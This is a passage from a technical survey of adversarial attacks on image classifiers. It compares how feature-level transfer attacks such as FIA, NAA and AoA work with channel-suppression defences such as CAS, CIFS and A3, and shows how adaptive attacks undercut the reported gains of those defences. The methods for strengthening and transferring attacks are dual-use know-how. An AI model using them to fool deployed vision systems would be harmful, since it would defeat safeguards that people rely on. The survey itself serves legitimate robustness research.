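Papers most often offer Grad-CAM maps as evidence. Wang and colleagues picked test images at random, altered them with FIA and several older attacks, and drew each network's map for the true class. With the older attacks, the source model's map moved off the object, but the other networks' maps still highlighted it. With FIA, the other networks' maps usually moved off the object too. Zhang and colleagues show the same effect for NAA with a picture of a mouse beside a lake.

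A heatmap that shifts from the object to the background mostly shows that the attack worked. Suppose a target model's evidence for "goose" is 100 on the bird and 5 in the reeds, and an attack reduces these to 2 and 4. Heatmaps are rescaled to a fixed range for display, so the reeds are now the brightest area. Any attack that removes most of the evidence on the bird can produce this picture, whichever features it used. FIA also fools other networks more often than MI-FGSM does, so a random sample of FIA images contains more successes, and more shifted heatmaps, even if successful images from the two attacks have similar heatmaps. A fairer comparison would use only images on which both attacks fooled the target.

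The maps provide information that the success rates don't. An attack can change a network's answer while the map stays on the object, as with the altered photograph of a dog and a cat in the Grad-CAM paper. If the map moves in the target model, that suggests the attack disturbed the evidence inside that network as well as its answer. But it doesn't show that the source model's weights marked the features responsible.

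Similar maps on unaltered pictures are also weak evidence that networks share features, because a map shows where a feature is, not what it is. Two networks can both highlight a goose's head even if one responds to the outline of the beak and the other to the texture of the feathers. Most ImageNet pictures also show one large object, which leaves few other places for a map to highlight.

AoA tests this more directly because it attacks the heatmap itself. With ResNet-50 as the source, PGD on the ordinary loss fooled seven other networks an average of 44.1 percent of the time. Shrinking the true class's map raised this to 48.3 percent, and changing where the map was bright raised it to 48.2 percent. The full AoA loss, which compares the true class's map with the runner-up's and adds cross-entropy, reached 57.4 percent. Drawing the source model's attention away from the object thus gained only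 about 4 points, and the rest of AoA's loss produced most of its 13-point advantage.

### Patterns that people do not see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue instead that the features networks share include faint patterns that predict the class well but that people do not notice.

A "feature" in their paper is any function f that turns an image into a number, so "pattern" is the clearer word here. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a pattern is useful if it goes with the label on average:

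E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ above 0

It is robustly useful if this still holds after an attacker has chosen the worst perturbation δ within the budget:

E[minimum over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ above 0

Suppose the average of y · f is 0.8 for the outline of a beak, and an attacker can lower it by at most 0.1. The outline is robustly useful, because its average is still 0.7 after the attack. A faint texture might have an average of 0.5 that an attacker can lower by 2, to −1.5. The texture is useful but non-robust, because the attacker can make it point to the wrong class. Ordinary training aims only for accuracy, so it rewards the use of both patterns.

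To test whether networks rely on such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which every label looks wrong. They altered each picture slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to another class, and then gave it that class as its label. A goose might become a picture that still looks like a goose but carries the label "swan". They trained new networks on these pictures and tested them on unaltered ones with correct labels. The table gives the accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 and on a restricted version of ImageNet:

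| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with correct labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered toward a random class and labelled with it | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered toward a fixed wrong class and labelled with it | 43.7 | 64.4 |

The last row gives the strongest evidence. If every goose is relabelled "swan", a network that learns from visible shapes will call real geese swans and score close to zero. The network scored 43.7 percent, where guessing would give 10, so the perturbations contained patterns that also occur in real pictures of the new class. The random version is slightly weaker evidence because, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge, a little visible information can leak into it.

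They then connected these patterns to transferability by training five architectures on pictures altered with a ResNet-50. The better an architecture did on the real test pictures, the more often adversarial images from the ResNet-50 fooled a normally trained network of that design. Five architectures are a small sample, and some designs may learn better from any data. But they also cite an experiment in which Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that do not transfer and found that a network could not learn the classes from them. Nakkiran's perturbations also show that adversarial images can exist without such patterns, so the account may not explain every case.

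This conflicts with the reasoning behind FIA. Wang and colleagues say faint patterns keep attacks from transferring because each network learns its own set, while Ilyas and colleagues say these patterns are why attacks transfer at all. They can both be partly right if networks share some of these patterns but not others. Masking might then help by keeping the shared ones, whether or not they belong to the goose.

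The two accounts can also overlap. A perturbation of 16 grey levels leaves the beak plainly visible, so an attack that suppresses a network's beak feature must do so by changing details that people overlook. A feature can respond mainly to beaks and still depend on such details. There is also no sharp line between what people see and what they miss. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical discussion, describes an experiment in which people chose the label they thought a computer would give to an adversarial image. For most of the images, they did much better than chance.

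The relabelled training sets suggest a way to test refined weights. A researcher could build one set with a targeted attack that uses raw gradients as weights, and a second with the same attack using aggregate gradients instead. If refinement finds patterns that networks share, a network trained on the second set should do better on real pictures than one trained on the first.

### Smoother gradients

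Averaging might also help simply by smoothing out fluctuations specific to the source model, without finding any particular kind of feature. In that case, it wouldn't matter whether the high scores fell on the goose.

The gradient relevance attack averages pixel gradients and uses no feature weights, so its success supports this view. FIA worked better with random masks than with Gaussian noise, which is weak evidence against it, because the noise might have done better at another strength.

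The accounts also differ on whether importance scores need to be faithful to the source model. They don't need to be if smoothing explains the benefit. The papers on FIA, NAA and SAFER measure success rates but don't rank their scores by faithfulness, for example by deleting features and recording how far the logit falls. Running one attack with several scores of known faithfulness would show whether attacks transfer better when the scores are more faithful.

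### Comparing networks with each other

A feature in one network has no fixed counterpart in another, so researchers can't compare weights feature by feature across networks, but they can compare scores for the pixels. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares adversarial sensitivity maps, which mark the parts of the input where a classifier is open to attack. The similarity between maps was near zero for two ordinary networks, and also for an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one. It was consistently positive between adversarially trained networks, even when their architectures differed.

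PGD images generally transferred weakly, but they transferred better among the adversarially trained networks, where PGD did about as well as OPS, one of the strongest attacks in the 2026 benchmark. Attacks therefore transferred best between networks whose maps agreed, as the shared-feature explanation predicts. But FIA and its successors are usually run on ordinary networks, whose maps hardly agreed. Either those networks agree in their middle layers in a way that pixel maps don't show, or these attacks transfer between them for another reason.

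Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, tested the effect of training on a larger scale. They trained 36 architectures adversarially and compared them with ordinary versions. For the main test, they altered 2,000 ImageNet pictures on four small networks of each kind, using an attack that combines integrated gradients with momentum and a budget of 16. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, of eight larger target models of each kind. Lower numbers mean better transfer:

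| Source models | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.2 | 26.6 |
| Ordinary | 48.1 | 32.9 |

The comparison is fairest within a column, where the targets are the same. Adversarially trained networks usually misclassify more unaltered pictures, which lowers every figure in the first column. Switching to adversarially trained sources lowered the accuracy of adversarially trained targets by 35 points and that of ordinary targets by only 6. The advantage held within convolutional networks and within transformers, and mostly held when attacks were transferred between the two.

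Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training gives networks similar robust features and therefore a common weakness. They support this with integrated-gradients maps of DenseNet-121, which make more visual sense for the adversarially trained version. This also fits the account of Ilyas and colleagues, because adversarial training discourages a network from using patterns that small changes can reverse, which leaves mostly the visible object. The shared-object explanation seems to hold best for adversarially trained networks. For networks trained normally, the gain of 6 points suggests that object features are only part of what they have in common.

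Sharing features may not be enough for an attack to transfer, though. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) starts from the idea that a network can represent more features than its layers have dimensions, so it stores them along overlapping directions. Changing one feature then also shifts the network's reading of others. If **v**ᵢ is the direction for feature i, the best change to that feature for moving an image from class j to class k is proportional to

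**v**ᵢ · (**v**ₖ − **v**ⱼ)

In an example layer with two dimensions, "goose" lies along (1, 0), "swan" along (0, 1), and a grass texture along (0.6, 0.8). The formula gives 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so strengthening the grass pushes the image toward "swan". If another network stores the grass along (0.8, 0.6), the result is −0.2 and the same change pushes the image toward "goose". The attack doesn't transfer, even though both networks use all three features. Rotating all three directions by the same angle leaves the result at 0.2, so two networks whose arrangements differ only by a rotation are open to the same attack.

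The study tested this on pairs of networks trained from different random seeds. Attacks transferred 98 percent of the time when the features in the data were all correlated, which made the networks arrange them alike. The rate was 33 percent when features were correlated only in pairs and 5 percent when they were uncorrelated. The paper links transferability to how networks arrange their features, which importance weights on a single network do not measure.

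Networks may also share features because they were trained on the same data. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that transfer depends heavily on how the source and target detectors are related. A shared backbone (the main body of the network) mattered more for one attack, while shared pretraining and training data mattered more for another. The study didn't check whether these effects persist when the detectors are retrained with other random seeds. Still, it points to a gap in the usual tests of feature-level attacks. Nearly all the networks in those tests were trained on ImageNet, so the tests can't distinguish features that any good classifier of geese would use from features peculiar to ImageNet's pictures of geese.

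### Suppressing channels that matter little

A defender could use importance weights to protect the evidence that an attack damages. Two methods from 2021 build such weights into the network, one per channel.

Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing*, first compared how ordinary and adversarial images activate the last convolutional layer. Adversarial images produced larger activations and spread them more evenly across channels, including many that ordinary images of the same class rarely activate. Adversarial training corrected the size of the activations but left some of these channels active.

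Their method, channel-wise activation suppressing (CAS), inserts a small module after a chosen layer:

1. Average each feature map to one number.
2. Feed the averages to an extra classifier with a single layer of weights, which predicts the class.
3. Multiply every feature map by that classifier's weight for the class, and pass the results to the next layer.

During training, the module uses the weights for the true class. Afterwards the label is unknown, so it uses the weights for the class it has just predicted. The network and the module learn together on adversarial images from a combined loss:

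L = J(final prediction) + (β/S) × Σ J(prediction of each module)

J is the cross-entropy loss, S is the number of modules and β sets how much they count.

As in class activation mapping, the third step multiplies each channel by the extra classifier's weight for the class. In the two-channel example, with weights of 3 and −2 for "goose", the beak channel becomes (12, 0 / 0, 0) and the plumage channel becomes (−2, −2 / −2, −2). A weight near zero almost removes a channel, and a negative weight reverses its sign.

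An attacker can exploit this. If the altered picture makes the module wrongly predict "swan", the module multiplies the channels by the weights for "swan" and strengthens the evidence for the wrong class. A feature-level attack avoids this problem because the attacker knows the true class and computes the weights from an unaltered image.

Bai and colleagues tested ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8 grey levels. The table gives the robust accuracy, the percentage of attacked images that the network still classifies correctly, without and with CAS. TRADES and MART are variants of adversarial training, PGD-20 is PGD with 20 steps, and C&W attacks the margin between the true class and the runner-up:

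| Training | PGD-20 | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 46.5 → 48.9 | 49.0 → 53.3 | 41.9 → 44.7 |
| TRADES | 52.8 → 56.0 | 50.9 → 67.2 | 47.5 → 48.4 |
| MART | 52.7 → 54.4 | 49.4 → 63.2 | 45.5 → 46.4 |

AutoAttack runs four different attacks and counts an image as correct only if all of them fail. The gain for TRADES is 16 points under C&W but less than 1 under AutoAttack, so most of the C&W gain came from a weakness in the C&W attack. Without the multiplication step, robust accuracy under PGD-20 fell to 44.2 percent, below that of plain adversarial training, so the extra classifier was not the source of the benefit.

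They also tried transfer attacks, using PGD images made on an ordinary ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10, these lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy by 5.1 points without CAS and by 1.0 with it. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the drops were almost equal, at 25.2 and 24.9 points. Neither test used a feature-level attack or an adversarially trained source network of the kind that transferred best for Awad and colleagues.

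### CIFS and the attack on CAS

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *CIFS*, object that CAS doesn't establish which channels it suppresses. They divided channels by the sign of their gradient and found that adversarial images strengthen channels that count against the true class. FIA's weighted loss is designed to do this. Even after adversarial training, about 150 of the 512 channels in the last layer of a ResNet-18 were far more active for adversarial images than for ordinary ones.

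Channel-wise importance-based feature selection (CIFS) computes its weights from gradients:

1. A small "probe" network reads the feature maps and produces a logit for every class.
2. CIFS adds the two highest logits, takes the gradient with respect to every feature, and sums it over the positions in each channel.
3. A function converts each sum into a multiplier that cannot be negative.
4. CIFS multiplies the channel by the result.

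The sums in the second step equal Grad-CAM weights up to a constant factor. In the example, they would be 3 and −2 if computed from the goose logit alone. A softmax, as in Score-CAM, makes the second weight almost zero, so the plumage channel nearly vanishes, whereas CAS would have reversed its sign. The probe substitutes for the later layers because using their actual gradient would require second derivatives during training.

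CIFS uses two logits because an attack often pushes the true class into second place. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 ranked the true class first on 46.6 percent of PGD-20 images and in the top two on 71.7 percent. CIFS reached a robust accuracy of 47.2 percent with only the highest logit, 51.2 percent with two logits and 49.9 percent with three.

Yan and colleagues also varied the function in the third step. A steep sigmoid, which removes negative channels and leaves positive ones almost unchanged, raised the accuracy from 46.6 to 49.9 percent. The softmax, which also ranks the positive channels, raised it to 51.2 percent. Removing negative channels therefore accounted for most of the softmax's gain.

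Yan and colleagues attacked CAS and CIFS by letting the attacker choose how much the modules' own predictions count in the loss. When the attacker ignored the modules, CAS classified 88.2 percent of images correctly after 100 steps of PGD. This was higher than its 86.7 percent on unaltered images, which means that the attack was following a misleading gradient. When the attacker concentrated on the first module, accuracy fell to 43.2 percent, below the 44.7 percent of the same network without CAS. Bai and colleagues had also included the modules in their attacks, but with the same weighting as in training. With a similar weighting, CAS still appeared to help in Yan and colleagues' tests, with an accuracy of 50.6 percent.

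CIFS was more robust, scoring 48.7 percent under the worst weighting. It scored 46.2 percent against a version of AutoAttack reduced to two attacks, compared with 44.0 percent for the plain network and 42.7 percent for CAS.

Much of this advantage depends on when training stops. Adversarially trained networks tend to become less robust late in training as they overfit to the attack. Yan and colleagues' main results come from the end of training, when the plain ResNet-18's accuracy under 100-step PGD had fallen from 49.5 to 44.7 percent. At its best point, the network with CIFS reached 49.8 percent, 0.3 points above the plain network's best. For the larger WRN-28-10, the best plain version scored higher than the best version with CIFS, at 54.2 percent against 52.0. CIFS seems mainly to slow the overfitting, which a defender can also avoid by stopping early. Combining CIFS with TRADES lowered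 robust accuracy from 48.8 to 43.7 percent.

### What later tests and defences found

Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, ran the official code for CAS and CIFS on two networks, three datasets and three kinds of adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, both methods scored below the plain network in all 18 combinations, by 0.5 to 2.1 points. Weaker attacks often gave the opposite result. With standard adversarial training of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, CAS scored 0.9 points and CIFS 2.2 points above the plain network under PGD-20, but 0.9 and 0.6 points below it under AutoAttack.

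This contradicts the AutoAttack gains in both original papers. The shorter version of AutoAttack could explain part of the difference for CIFS, and the training schedules also differed. Gonçalves and colleagues were promoting their own module, but they could have made the case for it without CAS and CIFS scoring below the plain network. Their results are the broadest available and give no reason to use CAS or CIFS.

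Later defences changed how they treat suspect channels and how finely they divide them. Feature separation and recalibration (FSR), from 2023, tries to repair non-robust features instead of discarding them, because they may still hold useful information. Under AutoAttack, FSR did better than the plain ResNet-18 in all six CIFAR combinations, but worse than the plain WRN-34-10 in two of the three CIFAR-100 combinations. *Improving robustness of convolutional neural networks using element-wise activation scaling* (2023) argues that one factor per channel is too coarse and scales each activation separately, much as attacks moved from scoring channels to scoring features.

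Gonçalves and colleagues propose a module, A3, that selects channels with a learned mask and computes a factor s between 0 and 1 for each one from the sizes of the activations. It multiplies activations by 1 − s when the network is in use. During training it also produces a second version of the activations, multiplied by 1 + s, and penalises the network if the shrunken version has a higher loss than the enlarged one. Under AutoAttack, A3 outperformed the plain network in all 18 combinations and every other module in 16 of them.

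Grad-CAM maps again illustrate this, with the enlarged activations highlighting background such as the sky and the shrunken ones highlighting the aeroplane or ship. But under AutoAttack, four-fifths of A3's gain on CIFAR-10 came from the changed training. The plain ResNet-18 scored 44.3 percent, the network trained with A3 scored 47.3, and the same network with A3 switched off after training scored 46.7. Reweighting the channels of an attacked image therefore added only 0.6 points, although it appeared to add 7.1 under PGD-20.
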